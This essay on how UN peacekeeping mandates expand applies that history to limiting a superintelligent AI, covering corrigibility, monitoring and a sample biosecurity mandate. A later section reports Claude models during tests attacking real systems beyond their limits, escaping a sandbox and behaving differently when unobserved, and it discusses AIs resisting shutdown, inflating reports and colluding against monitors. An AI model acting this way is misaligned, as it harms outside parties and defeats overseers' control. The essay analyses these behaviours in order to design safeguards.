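People mostly write about missions that grew, failed or became models, so the well-known cases cannot show how often mandates expand. *What is in a Mandate?* (Hellmüller, Tan and Bara, 2023) therefore covers all 113 UN peace missions that began or received a new mandate between 1991 and 2020. Of these, 54 were peacekeeping operations, and the others were political missions and envoys. The researchers read the UN's resolutions and letters, drew up a list of 41 tasks, coded each mission and had a second person repeat the coding.

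They then gave each task a weight. A minimalist task such as ceasefire monitoring counts as 1, a moderate one such as help with elections as 2, and a maximalist one such as judicial reform as 3. A mission's score is the average weight of its tasks. For example, a mission with two minimalist tasks, one moderate task and four maximalist ones scores 16 divided by 7, or about 2.3. A mission is minimalist if it scores exactly 1, moderate if it scores above 1 and up to 2, and maximalist if it scores above 2. By this measure, 45 missions were maximalist, 36 were moderate and 30 were minimalist.

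More than 60 percent of the missions had no change of mandate after their first year. MONUC, the mission in the Congo, was the extreme case, with new tasks in seven of its eleven years. Anyone who generalises from the Congo will therefore overestimate how often the Council enlarges a mission's mandate. However, the 60 percent figure includes missions too short for their mandates to change much, and it leaves out mandates that grew through reinterpretation. UNMIK took over the government of Kosovo and later lost it under the same resolution.

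The number of tasks per mission did not rise steadily either. Hellmüller and colleagues found an average of seven in 1991-2000, twelve in 2001-2010 and nine in 2011-2020. By then the Council had almost stopped creating moderate missions. It set up only two, compared with thirteen minimalist and twelve maximalist ones. The share of peacekeeping operations allowed to use force rose from 18 percent in the 1990s to 90 percent in the 2000s, then fell to 83 percent.

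The Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) dataset covers fewer missions in more detail. Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset*, coded 365 resolutions on 27 operations in Africa between 1991 and 2017. For each task, they recorded whether peacekeepers were to monitor it, assist with it or provide security for it, and whether the Council requested the task or only encouraged it. Two of the researchers coded every resolution separately and then settled their disagreements.

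The five oldest operations started with an average of 5.8 tasks, compared with 20.8 for five that began in the 2010s. Some of the increase comes from more detailed wording, since the Council now often lists army reform and police reform where it used to write "security sector reform". But the Council also added areas of work, such as reconciliation and economic development, that none of the early missions had at the start.

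Much expansion therefore happens between missions. One mission takes on a task, and the Council gives it to the next mission on its first day. A rule that stopped missions from enlarging their own mandates would not prevent this. Mandates can also shrink. PEMA divides the Congo mission's history into six phases. The Council dropped some of the mission's tasks in 2007 while adding others, then began a general reduction in 2016.

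### Why mandates grow

One explanation treats the intervener as an agent, someone who acts for others but has interests of their own. UN officials might want bigger missions because these bring larger budgets and more posts. If so, we would expect them to ask for more tasks than governments want to give them.

Oksamytna and Lundgren (2021), in *Decorating the “Christmas Tree”*, tested this on nineteen peacekeeping missions from 1998 to 2014. UN diplomats call an overloaded mandate a Christmas tree because everyone adds something to it. They compared the tasks that the UN Secretariat, its permanent staff, recommended for each new mission with those the Security Council approved. The Council accepted 212 of the Secretariat's 238 recommended tasks, rejected 26 and added 24 of its own.

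The Council thus added about as much as it cut. It rejected 12 percent of the proposed peacebuilding tasks, which tend to be slow and expensive, but only 6 percent of ordinary peacekeeping tasks. The tasks it added included protecting civilians, women and refugees, which may require force. Officials were more cautious than the Council about such work, and a former head of UN peacekeeping objected to treating peacekeepers as a SWAT team for bad neighbourhoods.

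Still, about nine in ten of the approved tasks had first appeared in the Secretariat's reports, so its officials took an active part. But they may have written what they expected the Council to accept. Oksamytna and Lundgren acknowledge this problem, and they compare only missions' initial mandates. Their results count against the idea that bureaucrats impose large mandates on reluctant governments, but cannot show who first proposed most of the tasks.

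The United States, which paid about 28 percent of peacekeeping costs, was more likely than France to cut tasks from mandates and less likely to add them. Governments that pay a larger share may be more careful, which fits the small budget and small mandate in Sinai.

Governments may approve some powers out of habit. For *The Use of Force in UN Peacekeeping* (2017), Howard and Dayal examined every peacekeeping mandate and interviewed dozens of officials, including representatives of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Since 1999 the Council had authorised force in every mission with both military and civilian tasks in a civil war. Yet none of the five wanted the UN to develop a real fighting capacity, and Howard and Dayal argue that peacekeepers use force badly.

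They call their explanation "group preserving". The permanent members owe much of their status to the Council's ability to decide on the use of force. Agreement is hard to reach, so once they have a formula they reuse it, even where it does not fit. *In the UN Security Council, Agreement, Not Discord, is the Norm* (2018), Howard and Dayal's short summary of the argument, adds that nobody wants to haggle over conflicts of secondary strategic interest. The Congo's intervention brigade, which the Council has kept renewing as an exception since 2013, looks like an example.

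Fear of blame could produce the same pattern. After Rwanda, a diplomat who removed permission to protect civilians would be in serious trouble if a massacre followed. Howard and Dayal rule out a change in the permanent members' beliefs about force, but diplomats can fear blame without changing their beliefs. Di Salvatore and colleagues also found that mandates vary much more than one would expect if the Council simply copied them, although this finding is about tasks in general, not force specifically.

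Some mandates probably grow because the original task, such as protecting villages in the Congo or returning refugees to their homes in Bosnia, was impossible without other work. The Sinai force avoids this problem because Egypt and Israel do the rest of the work of keeping the peace.

A difficult task gives people a reason to expand a mission, but the expansion happens only if some government wants it enough to provide money and troops. UNAMIR urgently needed a broader mandate in April 1994, and the Council cut the force instead.

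### Libya, 2011

In Libya the mandate grew although its central text stayed the same. On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's army approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised governments to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Resolution 1973 passed by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. It excluded a foreign occupation force and set no end date.

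Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the bombing lasted seven months. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels. In October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels caught and killed him. The Council then ended the authorisation, effective 31 October.

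The governments doing the bombing expanded the operation through their own reading of the mandate. No UN official pushed for this, and the Council did not add the removal of Gaddafi to it. Russia and China objected, but the United States, Britain and France were both carrying out the operation and overseeing it as permanent members of the Council, and they could have vetoed any attempt to end it early.

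Their defenders argue that civilians would be in danger for as long as Gaddafi had an army. That is plausible for Misrata, which his forces besieged for weeks in the spring, but much less convincing for Sirte in October, when the rebels were besieging the city. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that an operation to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

The ban on occupation held much better than the limit on purpose. Several governments sent military advisers, but no foreign army occupied Libya. An occupying army is easy to recognise, whereas almost any strike on Gaddafi's forces could count as protecting civilians. Although NATO read its mandate broadly, it ended its operation eleven days after Gaddafi's death. Libya had another civil war from 2014.

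### Do stronger mandates work better?

A mandate can stay small and still be bad, and most of the statistical evidence favours larger and stronger missions. *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations* (Di Salvatore and Ruggeri, 2017) reviews this research and concludes that missions are more likely to succeed with many troops and a robust mandate. The Conversation's *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think* counts more than a dozen studies that find peacekeepers protect civilians. Some studies, including work on Bosnia and Mali, find no such effect.

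In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019) estimated how missions affect the start, escalation, length and recurrence of civil wars, then simulated different UN policies for 2001-13. They found that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives, compared with no peacekeeping. In PRIO's *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here’s How We Tabulated This*, the same team estimates that if the UN had stopped peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict by 2013. Both results come from simulations, which assume that extra missions would have worked about as well as the real ones.

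The wording of the mandate seems to matter most when a government is killing civilians. Di Salvatore and colleagues added their data to an earlier study of monthly civilian deaths in sub-Saharan Africa's civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Rebels killed fewer civilians where the UN had more troops, and the mandate made little difference. Governments did not respond to the number of troops, but they killed fewer civilians where peacekeepers had orders to protect people or help the authorities do so.

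Where the Council only told peacekeepers to monitor protection, or only encouraged it, government killings seemed to increase. The researchers suggest that governments see a weak mandate as a sign that stronger action may follow, so they attack while they can. This explanation is speculative, but the result casts some doubt on the view that a cautious mandate can at least do no harm.

Troops also have to be near the people they protect, so a better-worded mandate would do little for a village with no base nearby. IPI's *Being Present Where It Counts* (2025) cites a study of every African mission with a protection mandate between 2000 and 2011, which found that peacekeepers protected civilians from rebels in the areas where they were deployed.

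All this is strong evidence against limiting a peacekeeper's means, but weaker evidence against giving it a short list of tasks. A mission could have plenty of troops and permission to fight, and still leave courts and elections alone, roughly as a night-watchman AI is supposed to. The evidence for that combination is mixed. Earlier studies that Di Salvatore and colleagues cite found that missions with many civilian tasks were better at preventing new wars than missions that only monitored a ceasefire. But Di Salvatore and Ruggeri describe research by Greig and Diehl in which peacekeeping made negotiations and settlements less likely, much as critics say happened in Cyprus.

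### After peacekeepers leave

*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025) examines violence in Africa between 1994 and 2020. Zeng divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and combined the locations of UN bases with records of fighting. The study compares how violence changed in places that received peacekeepers with how it changed elsewhere over the same period.

Conflict became less likely where peacekeepers had been, and stayed less likely. But the number of deaths rose in the long run, after the UN had withdrawn in stages. Both can be true if fighting breaks out less often but kills more people when it does. Satellite images of lights at night showed little sign of economic recovery. Zeng also found that the UN's 2013 offensive in the Congo reduced deaths in fighting between armed groups but had limited success in protecting civilians.

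The rise in deaths is a reason to worry about early exits, but it does not prove that leaving caused the violence. Governments and budgets influence when the UN leaves, and a conflict might have worsened anyway. Staying longer might also have only postponed the violence rather than prevented it.

There is little research on this question. FBA, a Swedish government agency for peace work, noted in a brief on closing missions that scholars had paid little attention to what happens after they close. The University of Oxford's *About the project* describes an attempt to fill this gap by studying Liberia, Haiti and Côte d'Ivoire, where long missions closed between 2017 and 2019. For now, people who set exit dates have much better evidence about what peacekeepers do while deployed than about when they can safely leave.

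### Hard conflicts and easy ones

The Council is likely to give a broad mandate to a mission in a long war with many armed groups, and such a war is likely to go badly under any mandate. Eastern Congo has had a mission with many tasks for decades and is still violent, but that does not prove the tasks caused the violence. Similarly, Namibia's short mandate may have worked because South Africa had already decided to leave.

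Kroeker (2023), in *Where do Peacekeepers go?*, found inconclusive evidence on whether peacekeepers usually go to the hardest conflicts, though many scholars assume they do. Only certain features of a conflict or country seemed to affect where missions went. If peacekeepers do usually go to the hardest conflicts, simple comparisons make them look less effective than they are.

Selection can also make missions look more effective than they are. Hellmüller and colleagues re-examined the UN's decisions from 1991 to 2016 and found that new peacekeeping operations were more likely after a peace agreement. These conflicts may have been easier to calm, so some missions probably get credit for a peace that the parties had already made.

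Politics affects the type of mission too. Where a country had a military alliance with a permanent member of the Council, the UN was less likely to create a mission with tasks such as promoting free media or good governance, though it was no less likely to create a mission overall. A narrow mandate can therefore mean that the country needed little help, or that a powerful ally kept the UN out of its politics.

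The fairest test would compare similar conflicts that received different mandates for reasons unrelated to the fighting. Macedonia comes fairly close, because China's veto of the UN force there probably had more to do with Taiwan than with the risk of war. But the war in neighbouring Kosovo came between the veto and Macedonia's fighting in 2001, so nobody can be sure that the peacekeepers would have prevented that fighting by staying.

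## Which limits would still hold for an AI

Human interveners mostly stayed limited because they were weaker than somebody else, usually the governments that supplied their troops and money. A night-watchman AI is supposed to be stronger than everyone, so this kind of limit may not hold for it.

### What changes when the intervener is an AI

An AI has no career to advance, and its designers need not give it pride or a desire for revenge. These advantages probably do less to limit its mandate than they seem to, because Oksamytna and Lundgren's results suggest that officials' ambitions are not the main reason UN mandates grow. Governments would ask an AI to do things too, and one that did its first job well would get more requests than a slow and expensive UN mission does.

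An AI would also lack some of the motives that restrain people. According to *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a government's staff may hesitate to break a treaty because they find the order immoral, fear foreign sanctions, or worry that the next government will prosecute them. Some also leak information. An AI loyal only to its government would have few of these reasons to hesitate. The paper also cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. In Somalia, General Hoar's protest got an order to disarm the militias removed, and Pakistani and Moroccan troops refused to carry out a second offensive, whereas an obedient AI would have followed both orders.

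On the other hand, an AI might keep a promise more reliably than a government can. Each High Representative in Bosnia interpreted the same few pages of mandate differently, and nobody can inspect the intentions of a future foreign minister. Governments could inspect an AI's training before they agreed to it, and an election would not change its instructions. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubted that this would matter much, arguing that countries can already make very strong commitments but rarely do because they don't know what they want to commit to. The terms of a vague promise would still be unclear if an AI were keeping it.

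Dependence on outside funding would be a much weaker limit if the AI earned its own money or became so useful that nobody dared to cut its budget. Withdrawing an AI would also be harder to confirm than withdrawing a battalion. Software can run on any suitable computer it can reach, so a government that closed a data centre would have to trust that there were no copies elsewhere.

Overseers would depend on the AI for evidence as well. If it reports that it has prevented a war, nobody else may have seen the preparations, and nobody can observe what would have happened without its intervention. An AI could report more threats to get a larger mandate. Even an honest AI would have to select what to report from far more data than people can read.

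Finally, nobody could force the AI out the way war and sanctions forced South Africa out of Namibia. People would have to rely on its cooperation unless its builders had installed physical controls before it became so strong.

### Rost's six tests

Theories of government take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, according to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks what happens to those theories when the assumption fails. The case he examines is a "bounded superintelligent authority", which has to meet five conditions:

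1. An AI far more capable than any human institution has a defined role in government.
2. A constitution limits it to a particular field, such as monitoring existential risks or checking that countries obey a treaty.
3. National and local governments keep all their other powers.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it by set procedures.
5. Its authority needs regular renewal.

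The night-watchman proposal roughly meets the first four, but its mandate has no expiry date. Rost also assumes the AI is at least trying to carry out its mandate, so any remaining problems would exist even if researchers had solved alignment.

He then applies six tests, each of which he first tries out on a human institution. An arrangement has to pass all of them.

| Test | Question | Human example | Result for a superintelligence |
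|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | A secret risk score that American judges used in sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Fails, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Fails, but better technology might help |
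| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

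A structural failure, in Rost's sense, comes from the gap in ability and would affect any version of the arrangement. Non-domination is the hardest of the six to satisfy. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A superintelligence would always be able to interfere in this way.

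Whether the failure on legitimacy can be fixed depends on whether people simply cannot see the AI's reasoning or could not follow it even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem. Rost expects the second, because an AI that used only arguments humans could follow would lose much of its advantage. He concedes that if the reasoning is only hidden, the failure belongs with the fixable ones.

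Rost's account of subsidiarity closely matches the history of peacekeeping. He describes three ways a limited authority grows and suggests a remedy for each. First, legislatures see it doing well and give it more to do, as the Security Council has often done with successful formulas. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to amend. Second, a crisis pushes the authority beyond its mandate and people approve this afterwards, so he suggests writing crisis rules in advance. Third, the boundary of its field is vague, as the duty to protect civilians was in the Congo, and he suggests having an independent body decide where the boundary lies.

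Rost argues that tests taken from democratic theory are not rigged to fail anything superhuman, because they give mixed results for human institutions. That is only a partial answer. If we define an AI as one whose reasoning nobody can follow, it will more or less by definition fail a test of whether people can follow its reasoning. The results for subsidiarity and resilience are more informative, because they depend on how institutions behave under pressure.

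### Would all the checks fail together?

Rost also argues that checks which normally work separately would fail at the same time. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to legislators, because they can tell how well it is doing and replace its governor if inflation gets out of hand. If the people overseeing a superintelligence could not follow its reasons, evaluate its work and contest its decisions, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all weaken together.

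In Iraq, the League's safeguards failed together because they all relied on information that came through Britain. British officials were no cleverer than the commissioners who supervised them, so checks can fail this way without any gap in intelligence. This suggests that giving overseers their own sources would be a partial remedy, as the UN did when it began sending missions to trust territories.

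The claim is less convincing for checks that require little judgment. Italy left Somaliland by a fixed date. UN observers counted the tanks leaving Eastern Slavonia. ONUC's last troops went home on the day its funding ended. Limits like these work only if the AI obeys or cannot resist, but nobody has to understand its reasoning. People who can't follow an AI's reasoning are still much safer if they can reliably switch it off. They may not know when to do so, and an end date helps by settling that in advance.

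People can also check many answers that they could not have found themselves. If an AI flags a sample as a dangerous virus, a laboratory can sequence it, but there is no comparable test for a prediction that an election will cause a war in eight years. Rost suggests confining such an AI to fields where people can judge it by results, which would favour a task like biosecurity over keeping the peace in general.

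### Corrigibility and the duty to resist shutdown

A corrigible AI accepts correction or shutdown, even though almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. Rost sees three ways to make a superintelligence corrigible, but none is satisfactory yet. The AI could sincerely value human control, but giving it the right values is itself the alignment problem. Its hardware or software could make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it could be too weak to resist, but then it would not be a superintelligence.

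Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the AI would accept control because it concluded that people's trust was useful. This seems fragile, because the same reasoning would give the AI a reason to resist if it later expected a shutdown to cause a war.

Roman dictators are Rost's closest human parallel. They took full power in an emergency for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. The six-month limit held as long as dictators could expect other Romans to stop them if they stayed on. Sulla and Julius Caesar, who had armies loyal to them personally, later took the office without a time limit.

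The night-watchman proposal makes corrigibility harder because the watchman must resist unauthorised shutdown, and therefore has to judge whether a vote to retire it was valid. Some delegate is under improper pressure in almost any important negotiation, so a very capable AI could nearly always find a defect in the vote.

Designers could avoid this by not asking the AI to protect itself. Guards and locks would protect its computers, the AI would obey any shutdown signal, and a court would decide afterwards whether the signal was lawful. But thieves or plotters could then switch it off, so a corrigible AI is much better suited to tasks where people can survive a mistaken shutdown. If the AI is holding back an army, an hour offline might be enough for a war to start. If it screens orders for synthetic DNA, staff can hold deliveries until it is running again.

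None of this helps if the AI only appears corrigible. Rost cites research on how a system can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended, and might behave well during tests but pursue that goal afterwards. Even a well-drafted mandate cannot rule that out.

### Treaties that AIs follow

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose "treaty-following AI", agents that obey their government's instructions but refuse to take any action that would violate a particular treaty. Their proposal extends law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. If countries could verify that their rivals' agents followed a treaty in this way, they would need fewer intrusive inspections, and a weaker country could rely on a stronger one's promise even after the gap in power between them had grown.

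A treaty-following agent treats the treaty as a limit on what others can ask it to do. A night-watchman has a duty to bring about peace, and its mandate authorises it to act without a request. A limit, unlike a duty, gives an AI no reason to look for more work, but it also means that treaty-following AIs would not stop a country that used ordinary soldiers.

Somebody still has to interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi want agents to reason about possible violations before they act. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that this assumes an AI can soundly judge what is legal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues more generally that instructions are nearly always incomplete, so an agent's authority is more like a continuing process of interpretation than a fixed mandate.

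Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having agents use the standard rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but those rules could make a peacekeeper's mandate grow. Under them, interpreters consider a treaty's "object and purpose", and in 1962 the International Court of Justice took a very broad view of the UN's powers by reasoning from its purposes. Later practice that shows the parties' agreement also counts as evidence of what the text means, so if an AI went too far and governments acquiesced, its lawyers could cite their acquiescence. Maas and Olasunkanmi's other option, special rules of interpretation applied by a tribunal, looks safer for an AI with coercive powers.

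### How present systems treat assigned limits

In July and September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found that the models pursued only the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. The incidents resemble mission creep more than rebellion, because the models kept to their task but went far beyond its limits.

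Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable. Its instructions did not list which systems were off limits. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Claude Mythos 5 is more worrying. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. Stronger hints that they were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Later, it admitted possible harm more readily if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which would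 give an overseer who relied on such a system's reports reason to be concerned.

An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. This may have been luck, since the model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

A configuration error does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a public site.

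Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Another test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

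These tests are meant to tempt the models, so the rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was in a test, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. UN visits to trust territories had a similar weakness, because the trustees knew when the visitors were coming.

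None of these models is a superintelligence, and a later one may be much more careful. For now, the evidence favours stating explicitly what is off limits rather than relying on an AI to infer it. It also suggests that an AI with no ambition of its own can still misread its limits because it is trying to finish the job.

### Several AIs checking one another

Rost examines a single AI because it is the simplest case, but thinks any workable proposal would probably need several with different objectives. Several AIs might report things that a single one had left out, so overseers would no longer depend on one source.

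Anthropic's incidents provide a small test of this idea. The company ran the transcripts through new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning afterwards. These missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, however, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and one set of filters would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth. So the checks did not all fail together, but one that relied on the model's own explanation failed when the model did.

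Another experiment suggests how to improve such checks. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Their design was the same, so the improvement came from looking at the evidence separately. An AI that checks another should therefore get the raw data first and the explanation later, if at all.

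AIs assigned to monitor one another could also cooperate against the people who assigned them. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one model working alone, so they provide no evidence about whether this would happen. One precaution is to reward a checker for finding violations, much as Germany's grievance made it the most demanding overseer in the League. A checker with that incentive will raise false alarms, and people will have to separate them from real violations.

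The limits on a group of AIs also depend on its voting rule. If any one AI may act alone, the one with the broadest reading of the mandate determines how far the group goes. Requiring all of them to agree gives that power to the one with the narrowest reading, and the group may then do nothing in an emergency, as can happen in the Security Council when a permanent member uses its veto. When people might be unable to reverse an intervener's actions, it seems better to require agreement before acting and to let any one AI call a halt.

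### A one-page mandate to prevent engineered pandemics

Preventing engineered pandemics is a more suitable task for a powerful AI than keeping the peace, because human laboratories can check much of the AI's evidence and people can do some of the work when it is off. There is also a real need for such prevention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In a trial where participants used its successor to work on a virus that infects bacteria, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the finding that no team's plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

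The International Atomic Energy Agency, a human inspectorate, offers some precedent. It checks nuclear material and leaves enforcement to governments. Its mandate has grown, but as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes, a major expansion came through the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Suppose thirty governments agreed on the following mandate for an AI.

1. Task. The AI detects attempts to make or release an engineered pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It has no duties concerning natural outbreaks, other weapons or public health in general.
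2. Means. It screens orders for synthetic DNA and data from listed laboratory equipment. It may hold a suspicious order or stop a machine once, for 72 hours. It may not enter buildings, use force, detain anyone or block publications.
3. Territory. It works only in member countries. Any member may leave with six months' notice.
4. Data. It deletes whatever it does not need within thirty days and shares nothing for other purposes.
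5. Interpretation. Five judges appointed by the members decide what this text means. Until they rule, the narrower reading applies.
6. Resources. The members vote on its budget and computers every year. It may not earn money, copy itself, alter its own design or train other AIs.
7. Checks. Human inspectors and an AI from another developer receive the raw data without its conclusions. The inspectors also place fake orders to see what it misses.
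8. Emergencies. If the inspectors confirm that somebody has released a pathogen, the AI may hold orders for fourteen days. Anything longer needs a two-thirds vote.
9. Expiry. The mandate lapses every three years unless two-thirds of the members renew it, and ends after nine years in any case.
10. Shutdown. Any three members may switch the AI off for thirty days, once a year. A majority may end its work. It obeys immediately and does not judge whether the order is valid.
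11. Handover. National agencies do a tenth of the screening from the start, and all of it for one unannounced week in every quarter. After the AI leaves, the inspectors stay for two years. During that time a majority may recall it once, for ninety days.

Every clause has a cost.

| Clause | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Growth into running health services | At first, nobody may know whether an outbreak is natural |
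| Means | Raids and imposed laws | A laboratory that makes its own DNA on unlisted machines can escape notice |
| Territory | Power over people whose governments never agreed | Attackers can move to a country outside the agreement |
| Data | Use of the system against dissidents | Old records that might reveal a slow plot disappear |
| Interpretation | An AI that widens its own mandate, as the High Representative did | New techniques go unscreened while judges deliberate |
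| Resources | Escape from outside funding | The AI may fall behind the tools that attackers use |
| Checks | Dependence on the AI's own account | More people see dangerous information, and the AI may recognise the fake orders |
| Emergencies | Improvised powers that become permanent | Fourteen days may be too short |
| Expiry | A mission that one government can keep alive, as in Kosovo | A quarrel about something else can end useful protection, as in Macedonia |
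| Shutdown | An AI that decides who may stop it | Mistaken or corrupt governments can create a gap |
| Handover | An exit that leaves nobody able to do the work | Screening gets worse for several weeks a year |

### Local obstruction

The AI might put a hold on a DNA order from a state vaccine institute because the sequence resembles part of a dangerous virus. Even if the government insists that the work is legitimate and refuses to let inspectors in, the hold ends after 72 hours and the institute gets its DNA.

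A High Representative might have imposed a law at this point. The AI can only give its evidence to the inspectors and the other members, who can stop selling equipment to the institute or take stronger action on their own authority. If the AI is right, a great many people might die while diplomats argue, much as they did after headquarters stopped Dallaire from seizing weapons in Kigali.

Letting the AI disable the institute's machines permanently would solve this case. But a false alarm could then halt vaccine research, and the AI would have executive authority over a whole science. A compromise would be to extend the hold until the government admits inspectors, if the judges agree that the evidence is serious. Even then, a determined government could leave the agreement and build its own equipment. This mandate is suited to stopping terrorists and careless laboratories in countries that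 cooperate. Stopping a hostile state would take something much closer to the night-watchman, with its surveillance and force.

### Deadlocked overseers

Suppose a trade war divides the thirty members shortly before a renewal vote. Renewal needs a two-thirds majority, so eleven governments can block it together, though none has a veto alone. If they do, the AI stops on a date that every would-be attacker knows.

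If the mandate continued by default, it would survive the quarrel, as the High Representative's did when the Steering Board could not agree on a successor. Choosing between these rules means comparing the harm from ending a useful mandate with the harm from keeping one too long. Governments can create another AI if they let a useful one lapse, though a pandemic might come first. If they let a more capable AI run for decades, they may find that they can no longer remove it, or that nobody remembers how to do its work. Lapsing is easier to defend here because national agencies have practised doing all the screening themselves, so protection would get worse but not disappear. It would be much harder to defend for an AI that was the only thing preventing a nuclear war.

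Members could also obstruct the court, as the United States did in 2019 when it disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking the appointment of its judges. If the court were disabled, the narrower reading of any disputed clause would stand, so obstruction could shrink the mandate but not enlarge it. The AI might then miss something that a working court would have let it look for.

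The overseers might deadlock, but they might also agree too easily, as the Security Council has about its brigade in the Congo. The nine-year limit would force the members to ratify a new mandate, which takes more effort than another vote. But if all the governments wanted a broader mandate, no clause could stop them from copying the old one and adding new tasks.

### Relapse after exit

A year after the AI leaves, the national agencies find matching fragments of a dangerous virus in orders from three countries. A majority recalls the AI with the same powers as before. The UN did something similar in East Timor in 2006, when it returned to police the country but not to govern it.

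By then the AI may be out of date. Members could train a successor with little time to test it, or they could store a copy of the old one and update it every year. A stored copy could return to service sooner, but it could also be stolen. Storing a copy still seems less risky than rushing a successor if the copy's computers stay disconnected until a majority votes to connect them, especially since Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

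Allowing only one ninety-day recall keeps the AI from returning permanently through a series of emergencies. But the recall may run out while the danger continues, and frightened governments would then probably sign a new, broader mandate. They would at least have better information than the Council had about East Timor's police and army. The quarterly weeks without the AI, with fake orders mixed in, would have shown years earlier which national agencies could cope and which needed help before the AI left.
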